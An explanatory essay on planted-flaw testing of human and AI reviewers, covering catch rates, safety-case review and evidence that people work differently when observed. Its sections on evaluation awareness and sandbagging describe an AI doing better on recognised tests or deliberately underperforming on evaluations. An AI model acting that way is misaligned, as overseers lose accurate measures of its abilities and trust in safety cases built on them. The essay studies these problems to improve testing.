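# Reviewers Behaving Differently When They Suspect Planted-Flaw Testing

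## What is planted-flaw testing, and why does it matter whether the reviewer knows?

Planted-flaw testing measures how well a reviewer, either a person or an AI system, finds mistakes. A tester puts known defects into a document, a program or a batch of evidence, gives the material to the reviewer, and counts how many the reviewer reports. Software engineers call the practice error seeding, and testers have used versions of it on scientific referees, crime laboratories and, more recently, language models.

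Planted flaws are useful because nobody has a complete list of the flaws in ordinary work. When a referee returns a paper with six criticisms, the editor can check those six but can't count the flaws the referee missed, and that count is needed to calculate a miss rate. Litvak (2026), in *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, faced this problem while looking for a fair way to test AI review tools. Having the models judge one another wouldn't reveal the flaws they all miss, and human reviews vary too much in quality to serve as the standard. So Litvak planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers. The best system caught 71 and the worst caught 30. The best system made 512 comments in total, most of them about something other than the planted errors. Nobody knows how many of those were right, because the original papers had other problems that no one had listed.

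Human reviewers have taken the same kind of test. In *What errors do peer reviewers detect*, Schroter, Black and colleagues (2008) sent 607 reviewers for the medical journal *BMJ* three papers, each with nine major errors inserted. The reviewers found an average of 2.58 errors in the first paper and 3.0 in the third, and training made little difference. Reading the journal's ordinary reviews could not have produced these figures.

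The statistical version of planted-flaw testing comes from software engineering in the 1970s. *Seeding/Tagging Estimation of Software Errors*, a January 1977 report for the US Air Force by researchers at the Polytechnic Institute of New York, credited the idea to Harlan Mills of IBM and compared it to a wildlife census. A biologist can release tagged fish into a lake, later net a sample, and estimate the whole population from the share of tagged fish in the net. Similarly, the share of planted errors that a debugger finds gives an estimate of how many real errors remain. Gerald Weinberg had suggested a similar scheme in 1970 to change how programmers behaved. Air-defence crews already put artificial aircraft on radar screens to keep operators alert, and Weinberg thought programmers would also search harder if they knew someone else had put errors in their code. Such a change in behaviour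 can spoil the measurement Mills wanted.

### Safety cases and their reviewers

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. The UK introduced the form in 1965 for its nuclear industry, according to *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026). Developers of aircraft, cars and medical devices now write safety cases, and some AI companies have begun to.

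Google DeepMind's case for its model Gemini 2.5 Pro is a short example. The top claim is that the model lacks the ability to cause severe harm by scheming, which means covertly pursuing aims its developers did not intend. This claim follows from two others. The first is that causing such harm requires both stealth at the level of the most skilled humans and situational awareness, meaning a working grasp of the model's own circumstances. The second is that the model lacks at least one of these abilities, and Google DeepMind offers test results as evidence for this.

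A reviewer's job is to find where such an argument fails. In *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case*, Barrett and colleagues (2026) had six people review the case for about a day a week over three months. They found that it never defined "severe harm" and that there were counter-examples to its premise about stealth. In July 2024, a faulty update from the security firm CrowdStrike crashed 8.5 million Windows machines without anyone having to hide anything. They judged that the test results only weakly supported the claim that the model would lack these abilities in deployment.

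*LLMs as Judges* (Yu, Sivakumar and colleagues, 2025) explains that a certifying authority accepts a case if it contains no major flaws in reasoning or weaknesses in evidence, so one missed flaw can turn a rejection into an acceptance. A case for an air traffic control system may run past 500 pages and cite nearly 400 supporting documents, and reviewers who have to work to find the argument may settle for checking its presentation. That is part of the appeal of using AI reviewers. Yu and colleagues tried four language models of the time as reviewers and found them useful, but prone to making things up and to giving criticism too general to help a developer much.

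The six people who reviewed the DeepMind case listed many flaws, but we still can't tell what share of the case's flaws they found. A tester could estimate this by planting some. For example, the tester might replace a cited paper with one that supports only a weaker claim, or delete the sentence that specifies what kind of deployment the argument covers, and then see whether the reviewer objects.

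### Catch rate and false alarm rate

The catch rate is the share of flaws of a given kind that a reviewer reports. A reviewer can score 100% by calling everything flawed, so testers also need the false alarm rate, which is the share of sound cases that the reviewer reports as flawed.

A reviewer told to be strict may reject everything, including sound work. In *SoundnessBench*, Ho, Liu and colleagues (2026) gave twelve language models 1,099 research proposals drawn from submissions to a machine-learning conference, and used the conference reviewers' scores to class each proposal as sound or unsound. With a neutral instruction, OpenAI's GPT-5.4 rejected 65% of the unsound proposals and 25% of the sound ones. When told to assume low soundness unless a proposal was clearly strong, it rejected every proposal. The same instruction was more useful with Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, which went from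 rejecting 28% of unsound proposals to 72%, and from 3% of sound ones to 34%.

The models had the same abilities under both instructions, but the instructions mostly changed how readily they reported flaws. A reviewer who suspects a test may also report flaws more readily, and a tester who records only the catch rate will mistake this for a better ability to find them.

False alarms are hard to measure, and Litvak did not try. Zubeldia, Bolliet and colleagues (2026) measured them in *Auditing AI peer reviewers* by running their AI reviewers on unaltered copies of the papers they had seeded with errors. Unaltered papers can still have flaws, so a panel of models and some mechanical checks had to judge each complaint. The paper's "false-positive rate" is the share of complaints that are false, while the false alarm rate defined above is a share of sound cases, so the two can differ. On fifteen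 machine-learning papers, GPT-5.5 made 131 complaints, 12 of them false. With longer instructions it made 69, 9 of them false. The number of false complaints fell, but the false-positive rate rose from 9% to 13%.

### The assumption underneath

Testers measure how many planted flaws a reviewer catches mainly to estimate how many genuine flaws the reviewer catches. If a reviewer catches eight in ten planted flaws, the tester would like to conclude that the reviewer also catches about eight in ten genuine ones. This holds only if the reviewer catches both kinds at the same rate.

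The 1977 report stated a strong form of the assumption, that a debugger is equally likely to discover any error in the program, but questioned it in the next paragraph. Programmers generally had the impression that some errors are found at once and others are hard for anyone to find. If the planted errors are mostly easy to find, the count overstates the reviewer's ability.

Recent benchmarks show how much the choice of flaws can change a reviewer's score. Litvak's first set of errors was so basic that the models immediately scored near the maximum, and their scores spread out only after a few rounds of subtler errors, many of them deletions. All seven errors that no system caught were deletions. Zubeldia and colleagues tested reviewers on astrophysics papers, including Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. With detailed instructions, it caught 91% of the planted numerical errors and 27%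 of the planted citation errors. It caught 61% overall, but the test used roughly equal numbers of four types of error, and nobody knows the mix in real papers. The 61% figure would greatly overstate the share of genuine errors it catches if most are misread citations, and understate it if most are arithmetic slips.

The assumption can fail in these ways even when the reviewer has no idea that a test is going on. It can also fail because the reviewer is aware of the test, and this can do more damage because the tester may have no sign that it has happened.

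### What the reviewer knows

In an open, or declared, test, the subject knows which material is the test. In a blind test, the subject cannot tell the test material from ordinary work, even if they know that testing goes on. That possibility matters because "the reviewer knew about the test" can describe three different situations.

The mildest form of awareness is knowing that a testing programme exists. *Implementation of a Blind Quality Control Program in a Forensic Laboratory* (Hundl, Neuman and colleagues, 2019) describes a programme at the Houston Forensic Science Center. A separate quality division invents cases, packages them like police submissions and feeds them into the normal workflow, with a target of about 5% of casework. The analysts know about the programme, and since any case might be a test, the sensible response is to take more care with all of them, which a laboratory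 may well want for its own sake. They then become more likely to catch planted and genuine flaws alike, so the catch rate remains a fair description of their work for as long as the programme runs.

At the next level, the reviewer knows that the current batch contains tests, like a debugger who is told that a program has been seeded with errors but not how many or where. The reviewer takes extra care with the whole batch, including the genuine flaws, so the catch rate may be accurate for that batch. It is weaker evidence of how well the same person reviewed last month's work without the warning.

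A reviewer who knows which item is the test, however, can put extra effort into that item and treat everything else as usual. This selective scrutiny can make the measurement invalid. Suppose a reviewer ordinarily catches half of all flaws but catches 90% on items they recognize as tests. If they recognize every planted item, the tester records a 90% catch rate while the reviewer still misses half of the genuine flaws. The recorded rate could rise further without the reviewer catching any more genuine flaws.

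Chemistry laboratories show what the extra effort can involve. Organizers of a typical proficiency test tell the laboratory beforehand which substance to look for. Tkachenko, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *A novel proficiency test to assess the animal diagnostic investigation process*, point out that the chemists can then clean and tune their instruments, mix fresh reference standards and scrub the glassware, which they would not do for an ordinary sample. For their own test, they sent fourteen veterinary laboratories a description of sick cattle with tissue samples, without saying what to test for. Thirteen correctly diagnosed lead poisoning. This design removed the advance notice of the target, but the laboratories all still knew they were being tested.

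Reviewers can move from one of these situations to another. By the end of 2018, Houston's analysts had completed 901 blind cases and recognized 51 of them as tests, some because the handwriting on the forms was too neat for a police officer. The centre gave a coffee-shop gift card for each correct identification and charged a dollar for a wrong one, which encouraged people who knew only about the programme to look for the individual tests. The analysts completed all 901 cases satisfactorily, so it is impossible to tell whether recognizing a test improved anyone's work. Language models can also suspect that they are being tested, an ability that researchers call evaluation awareness.

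### Four causes of a gap

A reviewer may catch more planted flaws than genuine ones for four likely reasons, which people often confuse. The reviewer may work harder because they believe someone is watching, which is the observation effect, often called the Hawthorne effect. They may expect flaws, and so search longer and report weaker suspicions than if they expected clean material. The planted flaws may be easier to find. Or the reviewer may recognize a planted item from some trace of how the tester made it, and save their effort for that item.

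Open tests in forensic science tend to mix several of these. *Blind testing in firearms* cites research that found the tests are too easy and that analysts may behave differently while taking them. Scurich and Albright (2026), in *Assessing the foundations of forensic identification evidence*, add that an examiner who knows how likely certain items are to appear may change the standard for calling a match, which is again the effect of expectation. Any of these could cause a low error rate on such a test.

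One result they discuss does isolate the effect of difficulty. Firearms examiners usually make errors on 1% or less of the items in tests from Collaborative Testing Services, a commercial provider whose president has acknowledged pressure from customers to keep the tests easy. In 2023 the company sent out four bullets for comparison with a known gun, which had fired none of them. One bullet came from a different type of firearm, and one of 279 examiners wrongly matched it to the gun. The other three were harder to tell apart from the known gun's bullets, and examiners wrongly matched those 19% of the time. The examiners knew all four comparisons were part of a test, so the difference in error rates came from the bullets, and hiding the test would not have made the easy comparison harder.

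## How does suspicion inflate a catch rate?

Selective scrutiny inflates the catch rate most when the reviewer recognizes every planted item, but few reviewers do. Most miss some of the tests and sometimes suspect ordinary work of being a test. The simple algebraic model below uses invented numbers to illustrate how much this partial recognition inflates the catch rate.

It needs four quantities:

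- r is the share of planted flaws that sit in cases the reviewer suspects of being tests.
- f is the same share for genuine flaws in ordinary work.
- h is the reviewer's catch rate in suspected cases.
- b is the reviewer's catch rate in all other cases.

The reviewer catches planted flaws at the rate rh + (1 − r)b, which is the same as b + r(h − b). In other words, the planted catch rate is the ordinary rate plus a bonus on the share r that arouses suspicion. The genuine catch rate is fh + (1 − f)b, or b + f(h − b). Subtracting one from the other leaves

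gap = (r − f)(h − b).

Suppose a reviewer suspects a test in 40% of cases with planted flaws (r = 0.40) and 5% of cases with genuine flaws (f = 0.05), and catches 95% of flaws when suspicious (h = 0.95) and 50% otherwise (b = 0.50). Out of 100 planted flaws, the reviewer catches on average 38 of the 40 in suspected cases and 30 of the other 60, for a score of 68%. Out of 100 genuine flaws, only 5 are in suspected cases, and the reviewer catches 52.25 of the 100 on average. The score therefore overstates the catch rate for genuine flaws by 15.75 points. The tester sees only the 68%, so they can't distinguish this reviewer from one who never suspects a test and catches 68% of all flaws.

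The model assumes that planted and genuine flaws are equally hard to find, and that suspicion matters only through h, so extra effort on a suspected case takes nothing away from the others. But a reviewer with fixed hours may have less time left for the other cases, in which case the test makes ordinary reviewing worse. If b falls from 0.50 to 0.45 as a result, the reviewer catches 65% of planted flaws and 47.5% of genuine ones, and the gap widens to 17.5 points.

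The result also depends on which genuine flaws the tester counts. If an error planted in a real document makes the reviewer suspicious of the whole document, the genuine flaws in it get the same extra attention. Comparing the two kinds of flaw within that document would show no gap, even though the reviewer treats documents without planted errors less carefully.

### When suspicion does no harm, and when it ruins the score

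The gap is a product, so it disappears when either factor is zero.

| Situation | r | f | h | b | Planted flaws caught | Genuine flaws caught | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Worked example | 0.40 | 0.05 | 0.95 | 0.50 | 68% | 52.25% | 15.75 |
| Suspects every case | 1 | 1 | 0.95 | 0.50 | 95% | 95% | 0 |
| Recognizes tests, works no harder | 0.40 | 0.05 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 50% | 50% | 0 |
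| Recognizes tests perfectly, middling reviewer | 1 | 0 | 0.95 | 0.50 | 95% | 50% | 45 |
| Recognizes tests perfectly, poor reviewer | 1 | 0 | 0.95 | 0.10 | 95% | 10% | 85 |

When suspicion is uniform, so that r equals f, there is no gap, however strong the suspicion is. This is the case for a reviewer who knows only that a testing programme exists.

Recognition is also harmless when h equals b, because the reviewer who spots a test does nothing different. Evidence that a reviewer can spot tests therefore does not show that the score is inflated. Nayan, Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability*, studied 37 language models whose weights anyone can download. They measured how well the models told test conversations from real ones, and how far test-like wording changed their answers to harmful requests. Only one of fifteen correlations across the study's different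 measures of awareness was statistically significant. Answering harmful requests is a different task from finding flaws, but the result is a good reason to treat r − f and h − b separately.

When recognition is perfect, the planted catch rate does not depend on b. The middling reviewer and the poor one in the table both score 95%, and planting more flaws of the same kind would never distinguish them.

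### Estimating how many flaws are left

A 16-point gap matters more when the tester uses the score to estimate how many flaws the reviewer missed.

The usual method estimates the total number of genuine flaws by dividing the number found by the planted catch rate. Suppose a tester plants 20 flaws in a safety case, and the reviewer finds 16 of them along with 24 genuine flaws. The planted catch rate is 80%, so the estimate is 24 ÷ 0.8, or 30 genuine flaws, with 6 still to find. But if the reviewer catches only 50% of genuine flaws, there were 48, and 24 are still to find. In the model, a reviewer with h at 0.95 and b at 0.50 has these two catch rates if they recognize two-thirds of the planted flaws and suspect none of the genuine ones.

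*Fault-Based Testing* (2007), a software textbook chapter, extends the wildlife comparison to a lake with two kinds of fish, chub and trout. Tagging chub gives an estimate of the trout population only if the two are equally easy to catch, so using special bait for chub makes that estimate unusable. Selective scrutiny has the same effect as the special bait. The procedure in *Seeding/Tagging Estimation of Software Errors* guarded against such scrutiny by keeping the debugger from knowing how many errors the tester had planted or which ones.

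Chance can also throw off an estimate from a small sample. In one example from the 1977 report, 25 errors are planted and a debugger finds 25 errors, 4 of them planted. The estimated total is 156 errors, including the planted ones, with a 90% confidence interval of 88 to 328. Planting more errors narrows such an interval but doesn't correct for suspicion. In the safety-case example, a 95% interval for the planted catch rate runs from about 56% to 94%, which implies between 25 and 43 genuine flaws, fewer than the true figure of 48. Planting 200 flaws would narrow the interval around an estimate that is still too low.

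Wildlife researchers call animals "trap-happy" if they enter traps more readily after their first capture. Using simulations, Nichols, Hines and Pollock found that this behavior makes population estimates too low. For a given difference in capture rates between marked and unmarked animals, the relative error was largest when capture rates were low.

That finding is about the size of the whole population. Someone deciding whether to trust a reviewed document cares more about how many flaws remain, and a small gap can also badly distort that estimate when the reviewer is very good. Suppose a document has 100 genuine flaws and the gap is 8 points. A reviewer who catches 58% of planted flaws and 50% of genuine ones leaves 50 genuine flaws, but the tester estimates that 36 remain. A reviewer who catches 98% and 90% leaves 10, but the tester estimates that only 2 remain.

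### What a wrong count does to a decision

Whoever decides on a safety case has to judge whether the remaining flaws could overturn its main claim. Suppose one flaw in twenty is serious enough to do so, and serious flaws are as hard to find as the others. With 6 flaws left, the chance that none is serious is about 74%. With 24 left, it is about 29%. A decision-maker who relied on the inflated catch rate would expect 6 remaining flaws instead of 24, and would wrongly conclude that the case is probably sound.

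*Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* recommends that someone assess, communicate and accept the risk of each remaining doubt about a safety-critical system. Nobody can do this for a flaw that nobody has found. Decision-makers can account for undiscovered flaws only by estimating their number or by relying on their general confidence in the review, and both depend on the catch rate.

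A safety argument can leave very little room for error. *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (Barrett, Fox and colleagues, 2025) examines a small fragment of an argument that an AI system poses no unacceptable cyber risk. All seven components of the fragment had to hold, so 95% confidence in the whole required 99.3% confidence in each.

Suppose a reviewer has passed all seven components, and the 99.3% confidence in each rests partly on the belief that this reviewer catches 80% of flaws. If the real figure is 50%, the reviewer misses flaws two and a half times as often as assumed. The doubt about each component then rises from 0.7% to about 1.7%, and confidence in the whole fragment falls from 95% to about 88%. Like the original calculation, this one treats the components as independent. Confidence might fall less for an argument with several separate lines of support for the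 same claim.

### The same gap without any suspicion

If planted flaws are easier to find, a reviewer who suspects nothing will get the same inflated score. If the catch rate for planted flaws is d points higher for this reason, whether or not the reviewer is suspicious, the gap becomes (r − f)(h − b) + d, and either term alone could produce a gap of 15.75 points.

*RTLReviewBench* (Mahmud, 2026) measured such a difference by asking twelve language models to review hardware code. Forty-two designs had two faulty versions each, one with a bug that a code-writing model had made by accident and one with a bug planted by changing a single operator. The reviewers missed 28 of 504 accidental bugs and 9 of 504 planted ones. They wrongly rejected the correct versions about equally often in both comparisons (22% and 21%), so they had not simply become stricter. Mahmud suggests that planted bugs are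 easier to catch because they change one visible symbol, while accidental ones are in code that a model generated to look right. The miss rates differ by less than 4 percentage points, but a tester relying on the planted bugs would estimate that the reviewers had missed about 9 accidental bugs when they had missed 28.

Models could conceivably recognize an artificial bug as artificial, but spreadsheet-checking software cannot suspect anything. In an earlier study with 17 planted errors, four such tools scored between 27% and 84%. Aurigemma and Panko (2010), in *The Detection of Human Spreadsheet Errors by Humans versus Inspection (Auditing) Software*, tried two tools on spreadsheets in which students had made 97 errors, and found the tools almost useless. The two studies tested different tools, so the drop is not a clean measurement, but suspicion can't have caused any of it. Human inspectors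 did about as well on the students' errors as other people had done on planted ones, so how much harder natural errors are to catch than planted ones depends on the reviewer as well as on the errors.

Aurigemma and Panko argue that the problem arises because people who plant errors tend to choose ones that are simple to define and manage. They suggest this may be why estimates based on planted errors have worked for easy errors but failed for hard ones.

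Planted flaws are not always easier to find. *An experimental evaluation of error seeding as a program validation technique* describes 408 versions of Pascal programs, each with one planted error. Planted and genuine errors were about equally hard to find overall, judged by how long the programs ran before failing, though individual errors varied widely. Occasionally a planted error corrected a genuine one. Andrews (2005) found that faults planted by hand seemed harder to detect than real ones, while faults generated by automatic rules were similar to them. A tester can't assume that d is positive, or that a value measured on one set of flaws will hold for another.

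The 1977 report considers addressing this problem by sorting the flaws by difficulty and making a separate estimate for each group, but this doesn't work for a group in which the debugger finds nothing. In the report's example, a program has 2,000 errors, 200 of them hard. The debugger finds 580 errors, none of them hard, so there is no estimate for the group a safety reviewer would most want to know about.

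### Reviewers who slacken

Suspicion can also make a reviewer try less hard, although the discussion so far has assumed the opposite. A forensic analyst with a backlog may hurry through a case they recognize as invented, knowing that no court will use the result. An AI system might do worse on purpose, which researchers call sandbagging. *Below-Chance Blindness* (2026) defines it as deliberately suppressing a demonstrated ability on evaluations.

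In the model, h is then lower than b and the gap turns negative. If h falls to 0.20 and the worked example's other values stay the same, the reviewer catches 38% of planted flaws and 48.5% of genuine ones. The score understates the reviewer's ordinary work, so the tester will overestimate how many flaws are left. Wildlife researchers get the same error from "trap-shy" animals, which avoid traps after their first capture and make the population look too large.

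This is usually the less dangerous mistake for someone deciding whether to accept a safety case, because it leads to more checking. But it can still make a tester discard a good reviewer, and it can hide an opposite error. If the planted flaws in this example were also 10.5 points easier to find than genuine ones, the two catch rates would match exactly, but only by coincidence. A harder set of flaws or a more diligent reviewer would bring the gap back.

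## Do human reviewers catch more when they know it is a test?

Recognizing a test inflates a catch rate only if the reviewer then does better work on it. Researchers can measure that improvement in people by comparing how they do the same task when they know they are being tested and when they don't. They have done this, or something close to it, for tasks as different as hand washing and reading X-rays. The results differ on how much knowing helps, and sometimes on whether it helps at all.

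### Working harder under observation

Hand washing is a useful first example because machines can count it when nobody is watching. *Quantification of the Hawthorne effect in hand hygiene compliance monitoring* (Srigley, Furness and colleagues, 2014) tracked two organ transplant wards for eight months. Soap and sanitizer dispensers logged every push, and the hospital's hand hygiene auditors wore electronic tags that showed when staff could see them. Dispensers within sight of an auditor recorded 3.75 uses an hour, while those out of sight at the same times recorded 1.48. The visible area had recorded 1.07 in the weeks before the audit. Auditors might have arrived at busy moments, so the researchers also checked the few minutes before each arrival, when the rate was 1.50. Staff cleaned their hands about two and a half times as often once an auditor came into view.

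Dispenser counts alone don't show how often staff should have cleaned their hands. Rahe, Exner and Kruse (2026), in *Validity of hand antisepsis adherence observations*, combined them with direct observation in a German intensive care unit. On ten mornings a student openly watched the staff, who cleaned their hands on 70% of the occasions that World Health Organization guidelines call for. Rahe and colleagues estimate from dispenser records on other mornings that the unobserved rate was about 53%. The rate may have been even lower. Staff used the dispensers 3.9 times per patient per hour with the student present and 2.6 times without, and reducing 70% by the same proportion gives 47%.

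Dispenser use fell back to its usual level as soon as the student left. The staff evidently knew what to do and did more of it while someone was taking notes. Who was observing also mattered, since a well-known hygiene specialist had recorded 80% to 85% in the same unit over the years. *Comparing human to electronic observers to monitor hand hygiene compliance* describes a similar gap in São Paulo, where human observers recorded 56% and 65% in two phases of a study and an electronic system recorded 40% when no observer was there. The electronic system also ran at night, so the hours don't match exactly.

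Hospital staff sometimes alert one another when they are being audited. In *Evaluation of Barriers to Audit-and-Feedback Programs That Used Direct Observation*, an infection prevention specialist described a nurse who saw the auditors arrive, went into the room where colleagues were doing their rounds, and told them to wash their hands.

People's tendency to behave differently when they know they are being studied is usually called the Hawthorne effect, after a Western Electric telephone factory near Chicago where researchers studied workers between 1924 and 1933. Output rose in a selected group, and many later writers attributed the rise to the attention the workers received. But managers also supervised that group intensively and made other changes, so the rise is poor evidence for an effect of observation alone. *Systematic review of the Hawthorne effect* (McCambridge, Witton and Elbourne,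 2014) excludes the factory data for this reason.

McCambridge and colleagues found 19 later studies designed to detect such an effect, all but one of them in health research. Twelve found a statistically significant effect of some kind, and five clearly found none. In eight studies where people were watched, or knew that someone was studying them, the pooled odds of the measured behaviour were 1.21 times as high as without observation (95% confidence interval 1.03 to 1.41). They warn against treating this as the size of a single effect, because the studies' methods and results differed so much. *Evaluating the impact of video cameras on participant behaviour in research*, a more recent meta-analysis, estimates that only about 15% of participants change their behaviour on camera.

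So the large differences in hand cleaning on some hospital wards may not carry over to other work. Cleaning one's hands takes a few seconds and no special skill, but a reviewer needs skill to find a flaw and can try harder without finding more.

### The same samples sent openly and blind

Drug-testing laboratories are a closer comparison because, like reviewers, they look for something that may not be there. In *Comparison of laboratory performance with blind and mail-distributed proficiency testing samples*, LaMotte, Guerrant and colleagues (1977) prepared urine samples containing drugs and gave them to hospital administrators and methadone centres, who forwarded them to their usual laboratories as patients' specimens. The same laboratories also received identical samples openly, by post, as part of a regular federal testing programme.

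According to Hundl and colleagues, the laboratories missed more drugs that were present and reported more that were absent when the samples were blind. Hundl and colleagues cite this result in support of blind testing in crime laboratories, although the laboratories in the study were doing clinical work.

When laboratories knew of a test, they missed fewer drugs and also reported fewer that weren't there, which requires more accurate work. A laboratory that only became readier to report drugs would miss fewer of them but report more that weren't there.

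In a later federal study, conducted in 1981 and published in 1985, Hansen, Boone and colleagues tested 13 laboratories that served 262 methadone clinics. The laboratories averaged 98% accuracy on open samples and 69% on blind ones, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Soaring Demand Erodes Drug-Test Labs’ Efficiency* (1986). The lowest scores were 76% on open samples and 11% on blind ones. The researchers judged only six of the 13 laboratories acceptable at detecting methadone, the drug the clinics were prescribing.

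A laboratory can do better on an open test than on a blind one without anyone working harder. Emil deVera, a toxicologist at the California Department of Health Services, told the newspaper that a laboratory with an outstanding chemist will give that person the test samples. Blind samples also go through ordinary collection, labelling and transport, where other people can make mistakes. Hundl and colleagues point out that an open test checks the analysis but is a poor check on the rest of the process.

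The 29-point drop is therefore best read as the difference between a laboratory's best work and its routine service. A clinic needs this figure when choosing a laboratory, but it probably overstates how much any one chemist improves when they know they are being tested.

Davis, Hawks and Blanke (1988), in *Assessment of laboratory quality in urine drug testing*, repeated the comparison with 50 commercial laboratories, which also seemed to miss more drugs in blind samples. But the researchers had significant difficulty running the blind tests and comparing them with the open ones, and described the extra misses only as "apparent". The difference is in the same direction in all three studies, but its size is much less certain.

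### Cancers slipped into routine screening

Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe ran a similar comparison with individual radiologists in *If You Don’t Find It Often, You Often Don’t Find It* (2013). Radiologists read screening mammograms, which are breast X-rays, to decide which women need further tests. Very few of the women have cancer, and a radiologist may not learn of a missed cancer for years, if ever.

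The researchers chose 100 old cases, 50 with cancer and 50 without, from women whose later history they knew. Screening had found some of the cancers at the time. The others were on earlier mammograms that radiologists had passed as normal, although the study's own radiologist could see the cancer in hindsight. The team gave the cases invented names and numbers and slipped them into a Boston hospital's routine screening work over nine months.

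Fourteen radiologists had agreed to take part and knew that a study was going on. The test was still blind, because they learned that a case was an insertion only if they tried to file an abnormal report on it, and none reported recognizing one beforehand. Each inserted case went to one radiologist. The insertions were few, raising the share of cases with cancer only from about 0.3% to about 1%.

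Nine months after this phase ended, six of the 14 radiologists read all 100 cases in a laboratory session of about three hours. They knew it was a study, and half of the cases had cancer.

The radiologists missed 30% of the cancers in the clinic and 12% of the same cancers in the session. They wrongly flagged 20% of the normal cases in the clinic and 27% in the session, but that difference could be due to chance. The results were essentially the same when the researchers excluded session readings by radiologists who had already seen the case in the clinic.

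Most of the missed cancers were visible to someone who was looking for them. Of the 15 that radiologists missed in the clinic, seven were found by all six readers in the session, and each of the other eight was found by at least one.

An 18-point gap could lead a screening service to underestimate how many cancers it misses. If a service finds 70 cancers and assumes the 88% catch rate from the session, it would estimate that it had missed about 10. If its catch rate in ordinary work is really 70%, it has missed 30. Evans and colleagues suggest that hospitals could routinely use such insertions to check quality, as airports already do with images of weapons in baggage scans.

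### Better discrimination or a lower threshold

The radiologists in the session caught more cancers but may also have raised more false alarms. Signal detection theory, a statistical account of decisions under uncertainty, separates two reasons why this might happen. The radiologists may have become better at telling cancers from normal cases, or more willing to report a cancer whether or not one is present.

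In the theory, each case gives the reader some amount of evidence for cancer. This evidence tends to be stronger when there is a cancer, but some cancers look harmless and some healthy tissue looks suspicious. The reader reports a case when the evidence passes a threshold.

The distance between the average evidence from cancers and the average from normal cases, in standard deviations, measures how well the reader can tell them apart. The theory calls this distance sensitivity and writes it d′ (radiologists use "sensitivity" for the catch rate itself, so the symbol is safer). A reader who is guessing has a d′ of zero. The position of the threshold is the criterion, c, which has its zero midway between the two averages. A positive c means that the reader is reluctant to report cancer, and a negative c means that the reader is ready to. If both kinds of evidence follow normal curves with the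 same spread, then

d′ = z(catch rate) − z(false alarm rate)

c = −½ [z(catch rate) + z(false alarm rate)]

where z converts a proportion into a position on the standard normal curve. For the clinic, z(0.70) is 0.524 and z(0.20) is −0.842, so d′ is 1.37 and c is +0.16.

The table compares these results with a laboratory experiment in which the researchers set out to change only the threshold. Mohd Norsuddin, Mello-Thoms and colleagues (2019), in *Radiologists’ Performance at Reduced Recall Rates in Mammography*, asked five radiologists to read the same 200 mammograms three times, at least two months apart. The radiologists could first report as many cases as they liked, then at most 15%, then at most 10%. Neither paper reports d′ or c, so these values were calculated from the published error rates, using the median rates for the second experiment.

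| Reading | Cancers caught | False alarm rate | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inserted into clinic work | 70% | 20% | 1.37 | +0.16 |
| Known study session | 88% | 27% | 1.79 | −0.28 |
| No limit on reports | 80% | 19% | 1.72 | +0.02 |
| At most 15% of cases | 65% | 8% | 1.79 | +0.51 |
| At most 10% of cases | 55% | 5% | 1.77 | +0.76 |

The limits cut the median catch rate from 80% to 55% but hardly changed d′. The radiologists could tell cancers from normal cases about as well as before, but they needed stronger evidence to report one. Mohd Norsuddin and colleagues report that another measure of accuracy, the area under the ROC curve, fell from 0.84 to 0.75. That fall may be an artifact of the limits, since readers gave graded confidence scores only to the cases they reported. With yes-or-no answers, the area equals the average of the catch rate and the share of normal cases correctly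 passed, and 55% and 95% average to 75%, which matches the reported 0.75.

In the study by Evans and colleagues, discrimination (d′) was 0.42 higher in the session and the criterion was 0.44 lower. The catch rate rose by 18 points. The lower criterion accounts for about 11 to 13 of those points, depending on which change one applies first, and better discrimination accounts for the rest.

The improvement in discrimination is less certain than the shift in criterion, because the clinic figures rest on only 50 cancers and 50 normal cases. A rough calculation that treats all the readings as independent gives a 95% interval of about −0.2 to 1.0 for the rise in d′, so there may have been no rise. The interval for the fall in the criterion is about 0.1 to 0.7.

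### Rare targets

Evans and colleagues attribute the difference to the prevalence effect, the tendency to miss more targets when targets are rare. Psychologists have found this effect in laboratory searches even when people have unlimited time to look at each image. As targets become rarer, people demand stronger evidence before reporting one and give up the search sooner. North American screening programmes find only about three or four cancers per 1,000 women (Wolfe, 2016, *Use-inspired basic research in medical image perception*), while a typical laboratory search has a target in half of its images.

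It usually makes sense to demand more evidence for a rare event. If a share p of cases contain a target and both kinds of error are equally bad, a reader does best by reporting a case only when the evidence is at least (1 − p)/p times as likely to come from a target as from a normal case. That ratio is 1 when half the cases have cancer and 99 when one in a hundred does. Radiologists rightly act on far weaker evidence than this, because missing a cancer is much worse than calling back a healthy woman, but rarity still raises their threshold.

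A batch in which half the documents contain a serious flaw would lower a reviewer's threshold in the same way, even if the reviewer never identified a planted item.

However, the radiologists in the session also knew they were in a study. Evans and colleagues acknowledge that their experiment changed both conditions at once and explain why they couldn't avoid it. If they had inserted enough cancers to make up 10% of the clinic's work, the radiologists would have noticed immediately. To make cancer as rare in the laboratory as in the clinic, they would have needed volunteers to read thousands of normal mammograms.

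They argue that greater motivation is an unlikely explanation, because radiologists should try harder for apparently real patients than for an obvious experiment. The hand-washing studies weaken this argument, because nurses and doctors caring for real patients still took more care when an auditor arrived.

Evans and colleagues also note that misses fell and false alarms rose, as usually happens when targets become more common. But anything that lowers the threshold for reporting a case produces this pattern, and readers in a study have less reason to keep that threshold high because no healthy woman will be called back for tests. Mohd Norsuddin and colleagues give this lack of consequences as one possible explanation for their own readers' behaviour. With no limit on how many cases they could report, these readers reported between 18.5% and 34%, compared with the Australian target of 10%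 for a first screening.

Better evidence on rarity comes from an experiment by David Gur and colleagues, described by Evans and colleagues. Gur's team varied the share of abnormal cases but kept every reading in the laboratory, so the readers always knew they were in a study. The readers' overall accuracy did not change with prevalence, but a later reanalysis found that their confidence ratings did, as they would if the threshold for calling a case abnormal had shifted. Rarity can therefore affect the threshold by itself, and it probably explains some of the difference that Evans and colleagues found. It is still unclear how much of the rest came from knowing about the study. Evans and colleagues suggest also inserting cases into follow-up examinations, where radiologists know cancer is more common. That would raise the number of cancers they expect without moving them into a laboratory.

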